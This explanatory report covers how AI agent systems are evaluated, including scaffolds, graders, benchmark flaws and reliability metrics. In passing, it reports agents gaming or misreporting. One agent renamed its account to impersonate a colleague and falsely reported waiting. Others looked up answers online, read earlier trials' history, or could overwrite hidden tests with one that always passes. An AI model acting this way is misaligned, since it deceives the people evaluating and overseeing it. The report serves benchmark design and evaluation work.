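# Evaluating AI agent systems: methods, costs and the capacity to carry them out

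## What an AI agent system is and how testing it differs from testing a model

An AI agent system is software that pursues a goal over several steps. At each step, a language model chooses an action, other code carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone adds a *scaffold* (the prompts, tools and control code that turn its output into actions) and gives the system permission to use something such as a web browser, a code repository or a customer database. Companies use agent systems to write software, answer customers, search the web and analyse data. Evaluating one means finding out how well it does that work, how often it fails and how its failures affect other people.

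The European Commission notes in its guidance on the EU's AI Act that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. Under the Act, a model is not a system by itself and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Researchers make a similar distinction. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, describe an agent as a backbone model plus a harness, a common research term for the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, how its actions take effect, and when the attempt ends.

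### One trial, taken apart

Suppose a travel firm with a dozen staff uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools, which let it look up a booking, read the refund policy, pay a refund and send an email. The firm lets it pay out up to €200 without asking anyone.

To test it, somebody writes a *task*. A copy of the booking database holds an invented customer with a €240 hotel booking. Twelve days before arrival she writes that she wants to cancel and have her money back. The policy returns 80% of the price to anyone who cancels at least a week ahead, so the right result is a refund of €192 to the card she paid with, a cancelled booking, and no other change. One attempt at the task, a *trial*, runs like this:

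1. The scaffold assembles the model's input from the firm's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the look-up tool and the booking number. It cannot reach the database itself.
3. The scaffold checks that the call is well formed, runs it, and adds the tool's result (price, dates, card) to the model's next input.
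4. The loop repeats. The model calls for the policy, works out 80% of €240, and calls the refund tool. The scaffold compares €192 with the €200 limit and pays. The database has now changed.
5. The model calls the email tool to confirm the refund, then outputs a closing message with no tool call in it, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop. A cap on steps, time or spending would also end the trial.
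6. A *grader* compares the database with the correct final state and records a pass or a fail.

That comparison leaves out the confirmation email. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's closing words from the outcome, because an agent can announce a flight booking when the database holds no reservation. The guide also outlines a refund task with several graders. Code checks the status of the ticket and of the refund, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the amount stayed within $100, and whether the conversation took ten turns or fewer. A second language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. The travel firm would have reason to use several graders too, because an agent could pay exactly €192 to a stranger who had found a booking number, and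 a check on the amount alone would pass it.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and control code around a model that make it act as an agent | Harness, agent harness |
| Task | One test problem with a starting state, instructions and a criterion of success | Problem, test case |
| Trial | One attempt by an agent at one task | Run, rollout |
| Log | The full record of a trial: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results and grading | Trajectory, trace, transcript |
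| Grader | Whatever decides whether a trial succeeded: code, a model or a person | Evaluator |
| End-state check | Grading by comparison of the environment's final state with the correct one | State check, outcome check |
| Model judge | A language model that grades trials or reads logs | LLM-as-a-judge |
| Evaluation harness | The software that runs the tests, records them and grades them | Harness, which also means scaffold |

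### Developer, provider and deployer

Up to three organisations are involved in building and using the refund agent. The *model developer* trains the language model. The *provider* builds the agent system, or pays someone to build it, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. "Provider" and "deployer" come from the AI Act, although the Act also calls the developer of a general-purpose model the provider of that model.

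One firm can hold several of these roles. If the travel firm buys a finished refund agent from a software company, it is only a deployer. If it rents a model and connects it to its own bookings, it is also a provider, because under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page a company can put a system into service for its own use. Anthropic holds all three roles because it trains Claude, supplies the coding agent Claude Code, and has employees who use Claude Code. The division matters for testing because firms in different roles know different things about the system. A model developer has never read the travel firm's refund policy, and the travel firm may never see the instructions inside an agent it bought.

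### What changes when the thing under test acts

To test a language model by itself, a tester sends it a question and a grader compares its answer with a key. Each question starts afresh, and the computer used for the test hardly matters. When testing an agent, however, the computer can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command line. The top entries on leaderboards for such tests are often only a few points apart.

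The deeper differences come from the loop, because state persists from one step to the next. Once the refund agent has paid, the money is gone for every later step. The agent's own notes also persist, and they can become wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified", which leaves the agent with no reason to check.

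Errors can therefore carry over into later steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository copied and the account still under the wrong name. Each of those 81 messages would have seemed reasonable to a grader that looked at it alone.

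Some actions, such as sending a message, also have effects that nobody can reverse, even by resetting the database. If the refund tool pays but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer receives two refunds totalling €384. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which a naive retry after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. To catch this, a tester needs an environment that can simulate a lost confirmation, which a list of questions with an answer key can't do.

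Finally, an agent can reach the same result by several routes. The refund agent may read the policy before the booking or after it, and a grader that requires one fixed order will fail good work. Sometimes the agent finds a route the test's author never thought of. In a customer-service benchmark, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better deal, but the grader marked it as a failure.

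Testing the model alone still has some use, since it can show whether the model follows instructions, plans sensibly and picks the right tool from a list. But *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests do not measure how an agent's own actions change what it sees next. Measuring that requires running the agent.

### How errors compound

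Long tasks are hard even for a system that is good at each step. If a task has *N* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. For a 20-step task, this is 82% when *p* is 99%, and 36% when *p* is 95%.

The same formula explains why small improvements per step can matter so much. At 99% success per step, the chance of completing the task drops below one half at 69 steps; at 99.9%, it does so at 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the feasible task is now ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

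For a while, a version of this arithmetic looked like an empirical law. The evaluation organisation METR summarises an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents face a constant chance of failure for every minute a human would need. The time horizon would then be a half-life, so a task twice that long would cut the success rate from a half to a quarter. The horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50%.

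Ord has since withdrawn the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes the retraction, that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and Ord's newer view that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao then shows that METR's curve cannot establish the newer view either, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. For example, if half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 20% risk, the average risk starts at 10.5%. After 20 steps, nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 1.3%, even though the risk within each task has stayed constant.

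So *p*^*N* is a baseline and no more. Real steps depend on one another, in both directions.

An agent's mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to execute it, and found that a model errs more when its context already contains its own mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect. The length of a task may also lower accuracy. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao found that when the task had twice as many steps, models were less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of that effect, so it may be smaller in other kinds of task.

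Agents also repair some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in the logs of agents working in browsers and desktop applications, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In one log, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and continued. The recovery rate was much lower on web tasks (66 of 201 errors) than on the others (659 of 1,202). Recovery here means that the agent corrected the local error, not necessarily that it finished the task.

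Wang and colleagues use a simple probability model to show how much an agent's ability to recover from errors matters. A run is clean, contaminated or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being permanently lost. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten survive. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. The agents with and without recovery make new errors at the same rate, so a test of single steps starting from a clean state would score them equally.

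### A score belongs to a combination of parts

If an agent's behaviour depends on the loop, then whoever writes the loop influences its score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Princeton University, set out to measure this influence by varying the model, the benchmark and the scaffold. The team ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, using several scaffolds, in 21,730 trials that cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier published scores were of little help for comparison, because four or more of these models had been run with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL's evaluation harness accepts any scaffold that provides one simple function. It records every model call and tracks cost as well as success. It also keeps the logs, in which the team found agents looking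 up the answers online.

A scaffold written for the task did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where they fix real software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On a web benchmark, Claude models did better with one browser scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so neither scaffold was best for every model. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort did not raise accuracy. This is too close to an even split to show that reasoning is harmful, but it means buyers can't count on more reasoning to improve accuracy.

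These scores are now out of date. They cover models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site says that the team has stopped adding new ones in order to work on reliability. The design remains more useful than the scores, and the results on CORE-Bench Hard best show why. An outside researcher ran the newer Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, where it scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand. This was far better than it had done with HAL's own specialised scaffold, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51.1% with HAL's scaffold, but Princeton University's *Claude Code* page lists it at only 42.2% inside Claude Code. Part of that nine-point drop may be luck, but Claude Code brought no visible improvement for Opus 4.1, although it greatly improved the result for Opus 4.5.

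Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their evidence includes results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another with the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4%.

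Studies from October 2026 weaken this claim. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added a control that most earlier comparisons lacked: rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. Changing the scaffold mostly made no more difference than a rerun. Across seven models and three widely used coding scaffolds, on the 45 hardest tasks, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) crossed three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7% and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues had said that a crossed experiment in which models varied more than scaffolds would count against their thesis, and this one does, though it is small. Earlier in the year, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) had likewise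 found that those two specialised products did no better than METR's default scaffolds for the two models it tried.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that mature coding scaffolds now let a model do much the same things, whereas HAL compared purpose-built tools with a generic toolkit. Some of the older gaps may also have come from scaffolds that were poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

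A model's score still needs to be reported with the scaffold used, because the average effect of scaffolds is small partly because large effects in opposite directions cancel. In Liu and Han's runs, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the two other scaffolds with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model on the hardest tasks. Cost also depended on the combination of model and scaffold. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. A travel firm therefore learns little about how well a scaffold will work with its own model from results with a different one.

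### "Agent performance" is not one quantity

Zhu and colleagues extend the argument. Suppose two entries on a leaderboard score 62 and 58. If both models ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools, budget and grader, the gap is evidence about how the models compare in that scaffold. If each model ran in an agent whose developers had tuned it for that model, the gap is evidence about two complete products and cannot be attributed to either model. Robustness is a separate property, meaning that a result holds when the tester deliberately changes the conditions.

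Zhu and colleagues therefore want testers to declare two things with every score: the *candidate boundary*, meaning which parts belong to the thing being compared, and the *condition policy*, meaning whether the tester held everything else fixed or varied it on purpose. Scores that differ in either respect should not appear in the same ranking.

The travel firm could ask any of these questions. If it has built its own scaffold and wants to know which model to rent, it should keep the scaffold fixed and swap models. If two vendors offer finished refund agents, it should compare the complete agents on the same bookings and under the same rules, regardless of which models they use. If it has already chosen an agent, it may want to know whether the agent still pays the right amount after someone rewrites the refund policy. A single "performance" figure in a sales brochure can answer at most one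 of these questions, and the brochure usually doesn't identify which one.

A common scaffold favours whichever models happen to suit it, and Zhu and colleagues accept that no reference scaffold is neutral. Their answer is to publish the scaffold's configuration, limit the conclusion to that configuration, and keep a separate track in which complete systems compete using any scaffold. They also acknowledge that a tester can declare exactly what is being compared and still set tasks that bear no resemblance to the work, or use a grader that marks them wrongly.

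## Task benchmarks: tests that check the final result

Most published scores for agents come from *task benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader that checks what the agent has produced by the end. The travel firm's refund task could be one item in such a set. The meaning of a score depends on how people built the tasks, what the grader can check, and whether the benchmark contains mistakes. Researchers have found serious mistakes in several of the best-known benchmarks.

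### How a benchmark is built

Yehudai and colleagues call τ-bench (tau-bench) the dominant benchmark for agents that deal with customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses two invented businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach this database only through tools, eight that read from it and seven that change it. It also has a written policy on matters such as returns. The tools enforce some rules, so a payment to an unknown card returns an error. Other rules are only in the policy, and the agent can break them. For instance, the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, even though the free allowance depends on the customer's membership tier.

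Real customers rarely say everything they want in their first message, so a second language model plays the customer. It has instructions that the agent cannot read, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions of each. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instructions tell her to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. The correct result is a return of the bottle with no other change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain the figures "54.04" and "41.64".

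The grader gives a score of 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the messages contain the required text, and 0 otherwise. This check is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it only works if each task has exactly one correct final database. Most of the labour goes into ensuring that. If the instructions don't mention a preferred payment method, the simulated customer may choose one card in one trial and a different card in the next, and the grader will fail one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a draft of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the log and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task that the agent rarely or never solved.

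The evaluation harness has to restore the starting state between trials, because anything left behind can help or hurt the next attempt. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier trials. Several trials can also fail together when they run short of the computer memory they share, and a tester who counts these as separate failures will wrongly blame the agent.

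The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. The agent can't fix a customer's phone directly, so it has to talk the customer through the steps.

### From a single call to a finished job

The simplest tests of tool use check a single call. If someone tells the refund agent to pay €192 for a particular booking to the card the customer used, the correct output is a call to the refund tool with that amount, booking and card. Early versions of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard worked this way, using fixed rules to compare the model's call with a reference. These tests are easy to run because they don't execute any tools, and when a model fails, evaluators can see which tool name or value was wrong. But a model could pass all of them and still pay refunds without reading the policy.

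Harder tests check whether the agent picks the right tools and calls them in a workable order. Yehudai and colleagues mention NESTFUL, in which some calls depend on the results of earlier ones, and ComplexFuncBench, in which the model must infer values that the user only implies. These tests are also harder to grade. One option is to compare the agent's sequence of calls with a reference sequence, but Anthropic found such checks too brittle and recommends grading what the agent produced instead.

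Sometimes an agent should not use a tool. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A test with only the first kind would reward an agent that searches for everything. Similarly, the travel firm should include customers who cancel three days before arrival and are owed nothing, or it may end up with an agent that refunds everybody.

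Task benchmarks let the agent run until it stops and then check the result. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a general shift from checking tool calls to checking completed tasks. Developers still need the simpler tests of tool calls, because they can't tell from a failed refund whether the agent misread the policy or mistyped the amount.

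### One refund, checked by its end state

To grade the travel firm's refund task, an end-state check needs a list of the changes that a correct trial makes to the database. The booking's status goes from "confirmed" to "cancelled", and one new refund of €192 to the original card appears. Every other row stays as it was. Different trials would then receive these verdicts:

| What the agent did | Final database | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
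|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy before the booking instead of after it | As expected | Pass | Yes |
| Announced a refund without calling the refund tool | No refund | Fail | Yes |
| Tried again after a lost confirmation and paid twice | Two refunds | Fail | Yes |
| Also cancelled the customer's other booking | One extra change | Fail | Yes |
| Paid without checking who was asking | As expected | Pass | No |
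| Paid, then promised the money by tomorrow when it takes a week | As expected | Pass | No |
| Opened ten other customers' bookings along the way | As expected | Pass | No |
| Paid the €192 in two instalments | Two refunds | Fail | Debatable |

Because the check compares the entire database, it catches any wrong change, including those nobody thought to look for. A grader that checked only for a €192 refund would also pass the agent that cancelled the wrong trip.

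The database check misses faults that leave the database as expected, such as careless reading, false promises and skipped precautions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy and still passes. Checking the log could catch that. The instalments are a different problem, since the firm has to decide whether they are acceptable and, if so, add a second correct answer.

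### Strict checks on larger jobs

When Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, an agent based on GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which grades just as strictly, tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a Tencent game, music service and meeting planner. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the database. Tasks require changing about 25 rows on average and up to 221, and an agent that gets any of them wrong receives no credit.

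A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the tasks. It could query the whole database and run code, whereas the agents under test can use only the product's own tools. It chose some records, changed them in a copy of the database, and saved the difference between the copy and the original as the answer key. The request to the agent describes the records by what they have in common, such as being unavailable songs in a user's favourites, without naming or counting them, so the agent has to find them all before it acts.

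| Model | Success with product tools only | Success when the agent can also run code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% |

The scores are averages over three trials per task. Kimi-K3 scored highest with product tools only, but it succeeded in all three trials on just 58.8% of tasks. Newer models have come out since, so these are probably no longer the best scores. The right-hand column shows the more lasting result. Adding one tool moved Opus 4.8 from third place to first and cut the average number of tool calls per task from about 60 to 16, because a short program can replace dozens of separate calls.

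Tasks that require more changes are not always harder. Agents did worst in the game, where the average task changes 9.5 rows, and much better in the meeting planner, where the average is 48.5. Inviting forty people to a meeting takes many changes, but it is simple once the agent has found the right people.

The E-Bench team kept a task if at least two of three models could reproduce the answer, and one of the three was Opus 4.7, which had written it. Models that share a misreading would therefore approve a faulty task. Tencent keeps the tasks private to stop developers from training on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to look for such faults.

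### Measuring agents by the length of the task

A success rate of 70% means little to somebody who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon tries to solve this by expressing an agent's ability in a unit that everyone knows, the time a person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task while METR records how long they take.
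2. Agents attempt the same tasks.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the humans took.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. An agent's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)), where *t* is the time a human takes and *a* and *b* are fitted for each agent. The chance is one half when *a* = *b* log₂ *t*, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). The value of *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

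*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures for an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon is about 55 minutes at 50% success but only about 20 minutes at 80%. A manager who assigned it 55-minute jobs because of its "55-minute time horizon" would see about half of them fail. The two figures imply a *b* of about 0.95, which means that each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about 60%. At 110 minutes, the predicted success rate is roughly 28%.

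Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and put OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at around 110 minutes. If the seven-month doubling had continued, the best agents of December 2026 would have a horizon of about 13 hours. Testing this directly requires many tasks of that length, and a skilled person has to work through each one first.

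This dependence on human timings is one of the method's main limits. The original study needed them for 170 tasks, and *BRIDGE* (2026) argues that the approach is hard to apply to other benchmarks without new human studies. The paper proposes estimating human time from how well a range of models do on a task. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the link between human time and difficulty for an AI, which is loose. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI systems fail at some tasks that take people a moment, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly complete others that take people extremely long.

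Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the link between human time and difficulty in the kind of data METR uses, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't have to mean constant progress, since the tenfold increase from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

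Ordinary grading mistakes also affect these tests. Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks had instructions to reach a stated score but graders that required a higher one, so agents that followed the instructions failed.

### The agent that did nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two assumptions on which all these scores rest. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task.

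An agent can pass 38% of the tasks in the airline half of τ-bench by doing nothing. In these 19 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty messages. It passed all 19 and scored 38%, ahead of the GPT-4o agent's 35%.

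These requests are reasonable to test, since a real airline gets them every day, but the grader scores a polite, well-explained refusal the same as silence. This also makes scores difficult to interpret. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests on 50 of these airline tasks, at least 7 of 14 real agents scored below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. A score of 10% is five tasks, so even if all five were refusals, R1 failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by staying silent. It probably changed bookings that it should have left alone, but a single overall score hides this. Reporting separate scores for the tasks to carry out and the tasks to refuse would show it.

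Language-model graders make a similar mistake. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their model judge gave points for empty outputs and for runs without the required files. They sent suspicious cases to a second judge, from a different model family and with access to the full log, and cancelled 143 positive scores across 9,218 runs.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help others avoid such problems. Its recommendations for tasks include keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and running an automatic solver to show that each task has a solution. For graders, it recommends listing every acceptable final state and checking that nothing else changed. For reports, it recommends publishing known flaws and comparing agents with simple baselines, the simplest being an agent that does nothing.

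They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and none met every standard for reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the hidden tests with one that always passes. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, one agent's score was too low. Real websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered the agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

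Such flaws are also hard to remove. Researchers have revised τ-bench since its release, yet *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on it, reports that some tasks are still unsolvable or lack a single correct answer. An audit of agents' logs also found half of the airline tasks faulty.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The best-known coding benchmark had both kinds of flaw. SWE-bench takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and gives the agent the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it for almost every major model.

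On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and that they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

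In 49 of these tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One task is to write a tool that reads Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one of them, the tests covered three separate bugs, but the description given to the agent mentioned only one.

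OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the rate of flawed tasks across the whole benchmark must be lower. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the best model was failing 19.1%. Most of the tasks it failed may therefore have been ones that no honest solution could pass.

Models did pass some of them, and OpenAI's other reason was evidence that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers thought nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the task description. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being tested, had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce fixes or descriptions for some tasks, and Gemini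 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. These examples prove that the training data included particular answers, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score.

Some tests were also too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite a study in which wrong solutions passed the tests on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and say that 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were incorrect as a result. The errors from lenient and over-strict tests don't cancel out, because they affect different tasks and models.

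The research organisation Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because it found fewer and milder cases of memorised answers when it questioned models on that benchmark.

### Would the maintainer accept it?

A program can pass every test and still be badly written. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, therefore built FrontierCode to assess whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, meaning accept it into their code. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). For every task, they listed *blockers*, which are faults that would lead them to reject a change, and less serious quality criteria. A solution that has any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share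 of all the criteria it meets.

Besides ordinary tests, the harness runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code. They have to fail there, since a test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the bug. Another grader checks whether the agent changed only the files it needed to. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent has chosen, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem, and a model judge reviews style.

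One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

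Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws its tasks from 55% more projects than the previous version and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent that learns of a bug in one place fixes the same bug elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The new version also separates models better, as eight models that scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 are now spread over 28 points.

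With a score of 45.5%, at least 45.5% of the changes must have no blockers, because an acceptable change can still lose points for style. The score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Cognition, which sells a coding agent itself, keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, so outsiders can't verify much of this. Epoch AI's page on *FrontierCode 1.1* is labelled "Not enough info". The leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified are a good reason to keep tasks private, but buyers then have to trust the company's own quality control.

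### What a public score tells a deployer

The travel firm can find scores on τ-bench or E-Bench, but no benchmark is made of its own refund requests. It needs to know how well those scores predict an agent's performance on them.

The success rate itself does not carry over to the travel firm, because it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent handles 95% of forbidden requests correctly but only 60% of allowed ones. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where 38% of requests are forbidden, it scores about 73%. If only 5% of the travel firm's customers ask for something forbidden, the same agent handles about 62% of all requests correctly.

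Rankings can also change with the type of task. Liu and colleagues ran 42 models in the same scaffold on 233 tasks from 22 benchmarks. Opus 5.5 scored highest on single-step text tasks, at 99.2%, but on text tasks with several steps and tools it scored 65.0%, behind GPT-6.1 Sol at 71.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on the single-step text tasks and 32.7% on tasks that combined images, several steps and tools. On E-Bench, Grok 4.5 led in the music service with product tools only but was in the middle of the field in the game, although both tests used the same scaffold and style of grading. Language also matters. *J-tau* exists because earlier translations of τ-bench relied mostly on machine translation, which produced unnatural conversations, so scores on those translations are weak evidence of how well an agent would serve Japanese customers.

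The firm can use a large gap between models on a benchmark close to its own work. If one model solves twice as many tasks as another in a simulated airline, and a do-nothing agent scores well below both, the weaker model is probably not worth a trial. A gap of three points is no basis for a choice, especially if the two models ran in different scaffolds. A high score does not justify putting the agent to work, because nobody has tested it on the firm's policy, its tools or its €200 limit. The firm needs its own tasks for that, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from cases that have already gone wrong.

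## Repeated and altered trials: measuring how reliable an agent is

Suppose the travel firm has written 20 refund tasks and its agent passes 12 of them. One trial per task can't show whether it would pass the same 12 tomorrow. Models usually generate text partly at random, and results can vary even when a tester turns that randomness off, because of rounding and changing loads on the computers that run the model. The firm has to repeat the trials to find out how consistent the agent is, and alter them to find out how it handles a badly typed request or a broken tool.

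### Two ways to score repeated trials

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1, but as *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

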